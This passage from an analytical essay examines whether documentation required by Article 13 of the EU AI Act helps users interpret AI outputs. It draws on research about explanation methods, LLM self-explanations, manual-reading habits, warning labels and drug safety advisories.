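The plot is exact for additive models, in which each fact contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. The points score for pulse, fever and age is additive, but a nurse who has the table of points has little need for SHAP.

### When do such explanations carry information?

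*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a general answer. A doctor who knows little about a system cannot tell which of many possible models it uses. The output rules out every model that would have given this patient a different score. An explanation of the output is informative if it also narrows down how the model could behave for other patients.

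If a model may be arbitrarily complicated, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals provably do not narrow down what it might predict for other patients. A flexible enough model can match the explanations for a hundred patients and still predict anything for the next. The same explanations do carry information if the doctor knows that the model is simple, for instance a decision tree with a limited number of levels, or if they come with a range of cases in which they are sure to hold.

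A counterfactual is informative without such help if it is the closest possible case with a different outcome, because every closer case then has the same outcome as the original. But the usual software searches for a close case and is not guaranteed to find the closest.

These proofs concern what a doctor can rule out with certainty, and real models may behave better than the worst case. According to the 2025 paper, explanations are still useful for exploring data and finding bugs. Relying on them for treatment is riskier, because a doctor needs to know which conclusions are safe.

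The result also shows a use for documentation that its critics tend to overlook. The doctor must know that the model is simple, and the provider can say so in the instructions. A sentence such as "the model is a decision tree with at most four levels" could make the on-screen explanation informative.

### Explanation cards

For complicated models, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card, which adds the missing range to the explanation itself. In one example, based on old German credit data, the system refuses a loan because the applicant has no savings, and it suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant's savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision. The card also describes similar applicants, all younger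 than 26.5, who would receive the same advice.

Their card for doctors is more technical. It gives the patient's score and a range of similar patients, in one example men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. For each fact, such as age, it shows a plot of SHAP values with two dotted lines, which mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the algorithm varies that fact for these patients. If the lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot for that purpose, so the card can reveal a misleading explanation even though it cannot correct one.

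Günther and colleagues left testing the cards on users to future work. Their proofs and examples show that a card can contain the right information, but do not show that a doctor on a busy ward would understand it. Related experiments are somewhat encouraging. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people understood counterfactuals better when they were presented as ranges rather than single points. However, in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), ranges also made people rely on the AI more.

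### Is a card a document or a design feature?

A card resembles documentation in that it consists largely of sentences, most of which the provider can write in advance as a template for software to fill in. But the software has to calculate the contents from the model each time, and a hospital that received only the blank template would learn nothing about a particular patient.

One way to distinguish documentation from a design feature is to check whether the text changes from patient to patient. The template and the guide to reading it are the same for everyone, so they are documentation. The completed card is different for each patient, and the provider has to build something into the system to produce it, so it is a design feature, even though it looks like a page from a manual.

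The distinction matters less for very simple models. A decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 16 possible endings, and the provider could print the rule for each one in the instructions. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, which is too many for instructions that Article 13 requires to be concise.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes three layers of duty: technical documentation, instructions for use, and explanations to affected persons. A completed card on the nurse's screen is none of these, so it has no obvious place in the Act. The instructions would still have to describe the card as a technical measure that makes outputs easier to interpret. According to Günther and colleagues, the card's capability to explain is what matters under Article 13. They add that a deployer could use an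 individual card as material for the explanation it owes an affected person under Article 86.

Only the system can produce a completed card. This supports the design reading of Article 13, but only for deployers that need the reason for each output. An employer that must explain a rejection may well need that reason. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor probably gains more from knowing how often alerts are right on that ward.

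### What changes with a language model?

A language model produces open-ended text, such as a summary of a patient's condition with a suggested treatment. The instructions have to make clear whether a statement like "no sign of spread" repeats the patient's record or is the model's own conclusion, even though the output is in ordinary words.

Reliability is much harder to document, because there is no single error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 language models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They divided care into six phases and scored the quality of decisions from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 for diagnosis but 54.2 for staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread. All 30 models scored below their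 own average in staging. Mistakes in staging were mainly wrong decisions, whereas in follow-up the models more often left out a necessary decision.

The wording of the request also mattered. Broad, open questions lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. Detailed checklists raised it, but the answers then made more claims that the patient's record did not support and met fewer of the safety requirements. Newer models may score higher, but a provider would still have to report results by task, wording and type of mistake. When using the alert, a hospital could correct for its own share of ill patients by looking up one number, but a language model's error rate can change when a doctor rephrases the question.

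Providers can reduce this problem by restricting the system. If a button always sends the same checklist about staging, the provider can measure how often the answers are wrong and put the figure in the instructions. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, has asked for comments on how to evaluate products that use generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency recognises that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these products.

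A language model can also give a reason for its answer on request, but the evidence is mixed on whether this explains the output. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions, such as the blood pressure at which a patient would no longer count as high-risk. The suggested changes usually reversed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, most suggestions failed to reverse the prediction. On income data, the share that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%.

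A later test is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. The observers were other language models, not people. Across 18 models, explanations reduced the observers' errors by 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The instructions could report this rate, but a doctor reading one explanation would not know whether it was misleading.

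The two findings are compatible, since an explanation can point to the right facts without locating the exact point at which the answer changes. Model size may explain some of the variation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from two families and found that larger ones were much better at producing counterfactuals that reversed their own predictions. It also found that asking a model to identify its key reasons first made its counterfactuals look more like human reasoning but often less faithful to its behaviour, so a doctor could find an explanation more convincing when it is less accurate. All three experiments used tasks with only two possible answers. For a treatment plan several paragraphs long, even defining when the answer has changed is harder.

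## Do people read instructions and find what they need?

The nurse could learn from good instructions that 0.7 is a rank, and the hospital could use a table in them to work out how many alerts will be right on its wards. But the instructions only help people who read them. Programmers have joked for decades that nobody reads the manual, and if they are right, Article 13 of the AI Act relies on a document that nobody will read.

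Article 13 instructions do not exist yet, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of household products, office programs and medical software, and from a survey that tried using the article's list of contents as headings.

### Does anybody read the manual?

Most people surveyed say they have consulted documentation, contrary to the joke that nobody reads it. *'Nobody reads the documentation'* (van Loggem, 2014) brings together earlier studies in which between 57% and 99% of people said they had consulted the documentation in question. The 99% figure comes from 400 users of a major word processor who were asked about its printed manual, and 65% of them said they had used its online help. Among 365 drivers, 59% said they had looked at the manual of the car they drove most often.

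Van Loggem left out a few studies with much lower figures because they covered only moments of frustration. Many of those moments came from network failures or saving a file in the wrong place, where no manual would have helped. This is a fair reason to exclude the studies, but including them would have widened the range.

Having consulted a manual once is an easy standard to meet, so van Loggem also measured how documentation compares with other sources of information. In the Netherlands, 69 students and 30 professionals imagined four situations in which they needed to know something about a program. For each situation, they could allocate up to eight tokens among six sources, with at most two tokens per source. Three sources counted as documentation: the supplied instructions, the help system and a book from a shop. The other three were online information, asking somebody, and anything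 else.

All the professionals and 88% of the students gave documentation at least one token, but everybody also spent tokens on other sources. Students gave documentation 248 of the 944 tokens they spent (26%), and professionals gave it 190 of 472 (40%). Both groups liked online information best and asking somebody second. The situations were imagined, and the professionals worked for a company that develops scientific software, so they may have been unusually patient with manuals. Both groups also left more than half of their tokens unspent. Some people may have meant that they would give up looking, while others expected one or two sources to be enough.

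In *Life is too short to RTFM* (2016), Blackler, Gomez and colleagues gave questionnaires about domestic and personal products to 170 people over seven years, and followed 15 people through diaries and interviews in two six-month studies. Most people did not read manuals, and most did not use all the features of products they used regularly. Having to consult a manual also appeared to put people in a bad mood.

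Novick and Ward (2006), in *Why don't people read the manual?*, interviewed 25 people in depth about the software they used. These people avoided both paper manuals and online help. Few had a paper manual for the programs they used most, and none complained about that. They turned to online help more often than to paper, but were just as likely to ask a colleague or experiment. They struggled to think of useful search terms, and the explanations they found disappointed them. Even so, they had not given up on documentation altogether. A companion paper, *What users say they want in documentation* (Novick and Ward, 2006), reports that users wanted documents that were easy to navigate and explained things at the right level.

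The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Suppose a nurse starts work without reading the manual and later looks up only one error message. In the surveys that van Loggem collected, this nurse has consulted the documentation. But if asked whether they read manuals, the nurse would probably say no. Neither answer would show whether the nurse understood the page about the error message.

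The findings on education are harder to reconcile. Blackler and colleagues found that more educated people were less likely to read manuals, whereas van Loggem's highly educated professionals used documentation more than the students did. Age may partly explain the difference, since the professionals were also older, and Blackler and colleagues found that younger people used manuals less than middle-aged and older people. The type of work may matter too, since a mistake with a kitchen appliance is less serious than a mistake in a survey of underground rock. It would therefore be rash to predict from either study how often doctors and nurses will read documentation.

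### Why people act before they read

People read at work for a different purpose than at school. Redish (1989), in *Reading to Learn to Do*, uses a distinction from research on literacy in the US Army and Navy. People who read to do something want information they can use at once and may then forget, while people who read to learn want to remember it. According to the research Redish cites, only about 15% of reading at work is reading to learn.

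An ordinary manual with a good index suits a nurse who needs to silence an alarm, because the nurse knows that something is wrong and can look up what to do. But the nurse needs to have learned that a score of 0.7 is a rank, not a probability, before the score appears, because nothing on the screen prompts the nurse to look it up. A nurse who mistakes the rank for a probability notices no difficulty and carries on working.

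Carroll and Rosson (1987), in *Paradox of the Active User*, give a more general account of why people skip instructions. Users want to get on with their work even though they know little about the system, and this leads to two problems. One is the production paradox, in which people who have got a system to work well enough do not stop to learn how it could work better for them. Reading the manual for an hour might save a nurse many hours over a year, but it would take an hour away from patients tonight.

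In the assimilation paradox, people understand a new system through what they already know. *Carroll's Paradoxes*, a university teaching note, gives the example of treating a word processor as a typewriter, which works until the two behave differently. A number between 0 and 1 is easy to misread in this way. The nurse already knows how to read probabilities, and will probably read 0.7 as a probability.

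Redish describes experiments at IBM in which John Carroll's group watched beginners learn a word processor. The learners skipped to whatever mattered to them and acted as soon as they read about an action, even in an introduction. They also formed theories about what was happening, and sometimes rejected text that contradicted those theories. So even a nurse who finds the right sentence in the manual may not give up a mistaken idea about the score.

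Writers can adapt to such readers. Carroll's group replaced a commercial manual with short cards, each with a realistic task, a few hints, checkpoints and advice on recovering from errors. Learners with the cards took half as long and made half as many errors as learners with the manual, and were much better at applying what they had learned to other tasks. Some still felt uncomfortable without a real manual.

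This is good evidence that a shorter text can teach more than a longer one. But word processing is well suited to short instructions, because learners can see at once whether a paragraph has moved to the right place. A nurse may wait a day to find out what happened to a patient, and can learn little from one patient's outcome about what the score means.

### Manuals for professional software

Many health workers read manuals, although many do not. Arts, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*, studied a program that advised Dutch general practitioners on the care of older patients and on drugs that prevent blood clots. Of the 23 doctors who had used it more than once and completed the survey, 70% said they had read the manual, 74% had attended a live demonstration, and 39% had watched an instruction video. The share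 who read the manual could well be lower in ordinary practices, because the 70% leaves out seven doctors who had hardly used the system, and all of the doctors had enrolled in a trial of it.

Doctors in a focus group seemed satisfied with the documentation but thought the manual was too long, at 22 pages with many pictures. A manual that covers everything in Article 13 could easily be longer.

A fairly high share of the doctors read the manual, but they made little use of the program and some found it confusing. It produced over 126,000 notifications during the trial, and the doctors clicked on only 3% of them, mainly because they lacked time and received too many. Some doctors in the focus group did not understand the two-letter abbreviations that stood for recommendations on the screen. None of them had noticed that new recommendations appeared in response to what they typed, which the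 designers had considered one of the program's main advantages. These doctors may not have read the manual.

*User perspectives on the Swedish Maternal Health Care Register* (Petersson, Persson and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of midwives who enter data on pregnancies and births into a national register. Four in five entered data at least once a week, but 51.5% of those who answered the question about the register's manual had read it. More than nine in ten of those readers agreed, at least moderately, that the text was easy to understand and gave them the information they needed.

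This suggests that professionals who open a decent manual are usually content with it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on documents. But these readers had chosen to read the manual, and they judged their own understanding. In written comments, some midwives complained that the manual did not cover particular situations and asked for proper training.

The midwives who skipped the manual may not have missed much, since about 98% of all respondents found the register's questions easy to understand. A score of 0.7 is harder to understand without instructions than a question about a baby's birth weight, so it could be dangerous if people using the score skipped its instructions at the same rate.

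### Finding an answer under the Act's headings

A nurse who does open the instructions still has to find the right page. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency in Healthcare AI*, ran the most direct test so far of the contents that Article 13 prescribes. They shortened Article 13's list to 12 headings, such as "Intended purpose of the AI system", and drew 24 questions that people commonly have about medical AI from a review of 105 earlier studies. The questions concerned accuracy, the human side of care, law and practical resources.

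The 812 participants lived in the European Economic Area and answered online. They were 238 managers, 115 health professionals, 229 patients with chronic illnesses and 230 IT workers. Each participant saw two of the questions and, for each, rated its relevance, chose the heading most likely to contain the answer, and stated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. Between 63 and 70 people answered each question. The table gives some of the results.

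| Question about the AI device | Most popular heading | Next most popular | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person oversee it? | Human control over the machine (71%) | Correctness, performance, resilience and cybersecurity (9%) | 3.61 |
| Does it explain simply what its results mean? | Capabilities to explain its results (63%) | Human control over the machine (21%) | 3.75 |
| Is there training for users? | Proper usage (46%) | Human control over the machine (34%) | 4.28 |
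| Are there patients it does not suit? | Performance with specific groups (44%) | Risks to health, safety and rights (21%) | 3.73 |
| Do insurers cover treatment with it? | Risks to health, safety and rights (29%) | Intended purpose (23%) | 4.38 |
| How does it handle complex cases? | Datasets (19%) | Correctness, performance, resilience and cybersecurity (18%) | 2.89 |
| Is it connected to the regional health system? | Three headings tied (15% each) | Computing resources and maintenance (12%) | 3.36 |

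Most participants agreed on a heading for some questions, including 71% for oversight and 71% for protection against intruders. But on 16 of the 24 questions, by Spagnolli and colleagues' count, the most popular heading received barely half of the choices or fewer. Its share was below 50% on 14 questions, and the other two appear to be those on which it reached 50% and 51%.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much they agreed with each other. They were most confident about insurance, where their choices varied widely, and less confident about oversight, where most of them agreed. Spagnolli and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the ambiguity. This holds for insurance, but perhaps not for complex cases, where average confidence fell below the middle of the scale. In practice, a nurse who is wrongly sure that an answer belongs under one heading may not find it there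 and decide that the manual omits it.

The question about what the results mean is the closest to the nurse's problem with 0.7. Most participants chose the heading "Capabilities to explain its results", and a fifth chose the one on human control, which in full also mentioned support in interpreting the results. Only 3% chose "Proper usage", though its place in the list shows that it evidently stands for the Act's entry on information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The researchers dropped the word "interpret" when they shortened that entry, so their labels caused part of the confusion. The Act causes the rest by putting help with interpretation under several entries.

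For a few questions, Spagnolli and colleagues found no suitable heading at all:

- whether the device or its user is responsible for a mistake;
- which regulations apply to the device;
- whether doctors and patients still deal with each other directly;
- whether the device respects the complexity of a medical case.

They conclude that the legal list is not equipped to meet these needs. That is a little harsh, because a provider cannot settle in a manual who is liable for a mistake, and whether doctors still talk to their patients depends mostly on the hospital. The criticism is fairer for the last question, because clinicians may well want to know which features of a case the system ignores, and a provider could tell them.

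The study has important limits. Participants saw only headings, so they could not browse the text, search it or try a second section after a wrong guess. The researchers did not test whether anyone would have understood the text. The questions had no official right answers, so the results measure disagreement rather than error. The device was imaginary, and the managers and IT workers did not necessarily work in hospitals.

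Article 13 also does not require providers to use its entries as headings. A provider could arrange the instructions around questions such as "What does the score mean?" and still include everything on the list. Spagnolli and colleagues similarly recommend an extra layer of navigation that leads from users' questions to the required contents, with different routes for different kinds of reader. They also suggest leaving space for local information and testing whether people can find what they need. A provider that supplies only a document could easily do all of this. The scattered choices are therefore mainly an argument for better instructions, although better navigation does not guarantee that people will find what they need. The software users Novick and Ward interviewed struggled to find the right search terms.

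### What clinicians want from documents about AI

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands three complete documents describing the same prediction model and asked what they thought. The documents were a model card, a Model Facts sheet (which adapts the model card for clinicians in the style of a drug label), and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist (which researchers use when they publish prediction models).

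None of the three formats satisfied the clinicians, who liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. But Model Facts left out the number of patients in the training data and the rules for including and excluding them, which the longer checklist covered better. Clinicians wanted these details to judge whether their own patients resembled those in the training data. One, for example, wanted to know whether a model trained on patients at one stage of cancer would suit a patient at the next.

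Clinicians also wanted more useful performance figures. The documents gave the area under the curve, a single number for how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. Several clinicians preferred figures for false positives and false negatives at the threshold where they would have to make a decision. They also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on, which is close to what the nurse needs.

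The participants praised the inclusion of limitations and inappropriate uses, but many of the AI experts said developers often fill in these sections too vaguely. The experts admitted that they could not easily identify the important limits without clinical knowledge. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, found similar results in its 2022 *User Studies*. The eight people surveyed ranked risks and limitations second among the parts of a model card they would read first, and found this part among the hardest to write.

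Clinicians in the Dutch interviews thought that colleagues would probably not read disclaimers, or would forget them while using the system. Many said that they or their colleagues had no time to read about a model. They suggested putting a short summary inside the software, with more detail available on request. They were divided on pop-up warnings, partly because clinicians already see so many.

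The interviews had 16 participants, too few to show how common these views are. All the clinicians worked in specialised or academic hospitals, and people who agree to an interview about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 did not take part, eight of them because they lacked time. Everyone also saw the three documents in the same order, which may have affected the comparison. Still, if these relatively keen clinicians doubted that they would read a page or two, clinicians on a busy ward probably would not read more.

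Readers also prefer different layouts, so no single one is likely to suit everyone who needs the information. The Dutch clinicians liked the idea of interactive charts for comparing a patient with the training data, but most of Hugging Face's respondents, who worked in jobs such as engineering, law and policy, found an interactive model card overwhelming.

### A short card or a full report?

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do better with less to read. They designed a card that describes an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain words, and compared it with a longer report on the same subjects. The 235 participants, all US residents, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

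Each participant read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email rating with report | Email rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
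|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

In all three groups, participants wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. They also rated the card as easier to use, with the largest difference among members of the public. Of the public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts. A sizeable minority wanted the report, and some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

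The improvement in the emails is large, but the researchers' measure of quality may have favoured the card. They gave high marks to emails with varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card sets out much the same subjects in separate boxes, so a writer could score well by taking one point from each. The ratings also measure how well people used the information in an argument, not whether they understood it correctly or would use the system well. Because the researchers designed the card themselves, an independent replication would be valuable.

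Bogucka and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much trust the AI deserved.

Article 13 also requires instructions to be complete, so these results do not prove that they should fit on a card. A provider could put a one-page summary before the full text, in line with the Dutch clinicians' suggestion of layers of detail. The summary would have to contain the facts that prevent the worst mistakes, so the provider would need to know what those mistakes are.

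### Buyers and front-line staff

The person who decides whether to buy a system reads under better conditions than the person who uses it. A member of a hospital's purchasing committee can set aside an afternoon, compare several products and send the provider questions. Reading is part of that job, and the emails in the card experiment resemble the recommendation the committee has to write. There is fairly good evidence that documents help these readers, especially when they are short and well organised.

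The instructions may never leave the committee or the IT department, and a nurse who joins the ward two years later may not know they exist. In the studies of reading habits, people who don't read have usually decided not to, whereas this nurse may never have had the choice. None of these researchers followed a document from a provider to a ward, so it is unknown how often documents fail to reach the ward.

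Buyers and front-line staff may also look for different things. In the survey by Spagnolli and colleagues, health professionals and patients gave top priority to knowing which types of patient were missing from the AI's tests. Of the 24 questions, managers ranked this one ninth and IT workers ranked it fifteenth. Health professionals also cared more about training and ease of use than managers and IT workers did. These rankings are uncertain because only about ten health professionals rated each question. If they are roughly right, a manager who summarises the instructions for the ward could easily leave out what the staff most want to know.

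A hospital can make up for some of this if one careful reader passes on the few facts that matter, so that not every nurse has to read 40 pages. For example, a member of the purchasing committee who reads that a score of 0.7 is a rank can put that on a notice beside the screen. If the committee just checks the accuracy figure, approves the purchase and files the rest of the documentation, nurses see the score without that explanation.

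## Does product labelling change behaviour?

A notice beside the nurse's screen reading "0.7 is a rank, not a probability" would be a kind of warning label. Researchers have studied warning labels on products from pesticides to cigarettes for more than 40 years, and have often measured what people did after seeing the labels.

For the label to work, a nurse has to notice it, read it, understand it, believe it, remember it when a score appears, and act on it. Suppose 80% of the nurses who reach each step complete it. Of 100 nurses, 80 notice the label, 64 read it, 51 understand it, 41 believe it, 33 remember it and 26 act on it. Even if 90% complete each step, only 53 act on it.

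A single weak step can stop most people from acting on a label. If only 10% of those who notice the label read it, and each of the other five steps stays at 80%, about 3 nurses in 100 act on it. Even if the other five steps were perfect, only 10 would. A provider that rewrites a manual in clearer language therefore gains little if hardly anybody opens it. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people can skip steps. A nurse who never reads the notice may hear about it from a colleague.

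### Experiments on warnings

*Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) combines 243 results from 66 papers on warning labels, covering 33,243 participants. The table gives the average correlation between labels and each outcome. It separates labels about safe use from labels meant to make people cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol.

| Outcome | Labels about safe use | Labels about cutting down or stopping |
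|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement (such as how dangerous the product seems) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

In an experiment where half the people see a label and half of all participants behave safely, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% of those who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 30% of the others. A correlation of 0.18 would mean 59% and 41%. This is only a rough guide, because many of the experiments compared two versions of a label, not people who saw a label with people who didn't.

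Labels about safe use changed behaviour more, probably because they are easy to obey. Putting on gloves takes a few seconds, but giving up smoking can take years. Purmehdi similarly attributes the difference to the effort of complying. A nurse needs no effort to accept that 0.7 is a rank. Following an instruction to verify every score independently takes time on every shift, so the higher figure for safe-use labels may not apply to it.

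Different experiments in the table measured different outcomes, so the decline from one step to the next does not show the same people dropping out. This downward trend was statistically significant only for labels about cutting down or stopping.

The averages for behaviour probably overstate how well labels work. Purmehdi's measure of behaviour included some intentions, such as a plan to quit smoking, and even opinions on whether a label would encourage others to quit. Most of the results came from experiments, which can exaggerate effects. The results also varied so much that the correlation with behaviour in any one study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.30, which would mean that the label backfired, and 0.88. The journal version, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), gives the same averages. In both versions, labels had a larger effect (0.49) when other communication,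 such as advertising, also carried the warning. That is more encouraging for hospitals that train their staff than for a provider that relies on the label alone.

Warnings on sugary drinks are a clearer example of labels that people notice but do little about. *Sugary drink warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. Warnings made people notice labels more, by 0.83 standard deviations, but reduced purchases by only 0.17. That reduction is small, though it could matter across a population.

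Outside experiments, many people do not even recall the label. Coomber, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Do consumers ‘Get the facts’?*, surveyed 561 Australians aged 18 to 45 about voluntary warnings on alcohol. At most 16% recalled a warning. None recalled the logo that directed them to a website, and 7.3% had visited the site. This suggests that few people may follow a link or QR code in a manual.

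More prominent labels can have more effect. *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels* describes a Canadian trial in which researchers put new labels, including a cancer warning, on most of the alcohol in participating shops. People remembered the new labels better, and alcohol sales fell compared with a municipality that did not have them. But the same review also covers a large online study in the UK, in which adding a text warning changed neither drinkers' sense of their own risk nor their motivation to drink less.

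### Doctors and changed drug labels

Doctors are a closer match for people who use AI systems at work. They have professional training and legal responsibilities, and must apply general information to individual patients.

Cisapride was a drug for digestive problems that could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. In June 1998, the FDA added to the boxed warning on its label, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before with the year after, using the records of more than 20,000 patients in each period. They counted the patients who, according to the label, should not have been taking the drug.

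| Patients' health plan | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

Smalley and colleagues concluded that the action had no material effect. The fall was also small among patients who started the drug after the change, so doctors continuing old prescriptions can't fully explain the result. However, the drug already had a boxed warning, so the study measured only the effect of adding to it. Some doctors may also have known the risk and accepted it, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 58%.

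Warnings about troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could damage the liver, changed what doctors did, but not nearly enough. *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005) covers patients in Ohio's Medicaid programme. The share who had a liver test before starting treatment rose from under 9% to 14% after warnings and peaked at about 26%. Even at the peak, about three in four patients started without a test. The drug left the US market after three years and 90 reported cases of liver failure.

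Researchers may be more likely to study drugs whose warnings failed, so a broader sample is useful. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) examined 24 official warnings from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, which were issued as alerts and letters rather than labels. For each warning, they used prescriptions from the previous two years to predict those for the next 11 months, then compared the prediction with actual prescriptions. They adjusted for changes in a country that had not issued the warning or, where that wasn't possible, for changes in an earlier period.

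Prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%) after the 20 warnings that did not concern doses. The four warnings about doses had no statistically significant effect. A small fall can still mean a warning worked, since a warning that applies to one patient in twenty should not halve prescriptions. However, total prescriptions cannot show whether the right patients stopped taking a drug.

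Evidence is mixed on whether warnings change behaviour more when they tell doctors exactly what to do. Morrow and colleagues cite a review of official UK warnings by Weatherburn and colleagues. Prescribing moved 34% in the intended direction when regulators recommended a change because they had altered or restricted a drug's approved uses, and 11% when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. But in their own data, Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between warnings with and without explicit advice on prescribing. It would still be sensible for AI providers to prefer "repeat the blood test before acting on a score above 0.6" to "use with caution".

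A warning can also change behaviour for the worse. In 2005, the FDA began requiring antidepressants to carry a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people who take them, partly so that doctors would monitor patients more closely. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes a 2024 systematic review that found the warnings may instead have reduced mental health care and increased drug poisonings and suicides. Similarly, a hospital that reads a long list of an AI system's faults could tell its nurses to ignore the system's alerts, including the correct ones.

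### Who reads contract terms?

Online software shoppers read far less than any of the professionals in these studies. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Since shoppers can compare products online so easily, the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms rather than the effort of getting access to them.

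Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making a product's licence terms more prominent had little effect on how many people read them. Those who did read them were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided.

These figures should not be applied directly to AI instructions. A shopper cannot negotiate the licence and will probably never need it, so ignoring it is reasonable. But a nurse needs to know what a score means on every shift, and most of the Dutch doctors in the trial of advice software said they had read its manual. The figures are more useful as evidence that making a text accessible and prominent does little to get it read if people expect it to be long, dull and irrelevant.

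In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), Ayres and Schwartz suggest that sellers find out which terms consumers expect. Sellers could then enforce a term that was worse than expected only if they put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. They would have to leave terms that met or exceeded expectations out of the box, because every unnecessary line uses up readers' attention.

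The same idea would suit AI instructions well. The box should say that the system's output is a rank, because nurses probably expect a number between 0 and 1 to be a probability. It doesn't need a general statement that the system is not always right, because nurses already expect some mistakes. The provider would first have to ask nurses what they assume, which Article 13 of the AI Act does not explicitly require.

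### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem goes much deeper than bad design. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they criticise laws that make one party give another standard information, such as loan terms or surgical consent forms, so that the other can choose well. Article 13 fits this description fairly well, although its recipients are organisations.

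*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of a book by two professors, concludes that laws requiring disclosure fail, that no reform can repair them, and that their harms can outweigh their benefits. The summary accepts that information can help people and that disclosure laws address a real problem, but argues that their success depends on too many people doing difficult things. Lawmakers must decide what information matters, companies must gather it and present it honestly, and readers must find the time to study it and the skill to use it. Such laws also look cheap and harmless, which attracts lawmakers who might otherwise have passed something better.

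*TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of the book, explains Ben-Shahar and Schneider's further argument that people dislike making decisions and often put little effort into them, and that each new document takes attention away from the others. They counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage signing. They also doubt that simplifying disclosures helps, because the decisions themselves are complicated. An annual percentage rate lets a borrower compare similar loans, but it does not settle whether to prefer a low rate or low monthly payments. Similarly, an accuracy figure for an AI system does not show a hospital whether missed patients or false alarms would do more harm on its wards.

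The worry that documentation requirements will displace better rules is only partly justified for the AI Act, which also requires risk management and human oversight. It becomes more serious if regulators accept a paragraph in the manual when the provider could have changed the interface.

### Does disclosure ever work?

Bubb agrees that disclosure often fails to improve careful decisions but rejects a general presumption against it. Researchers should test which disclosures work. Some work by influencing quick, intuitive choices, without teaching people much.

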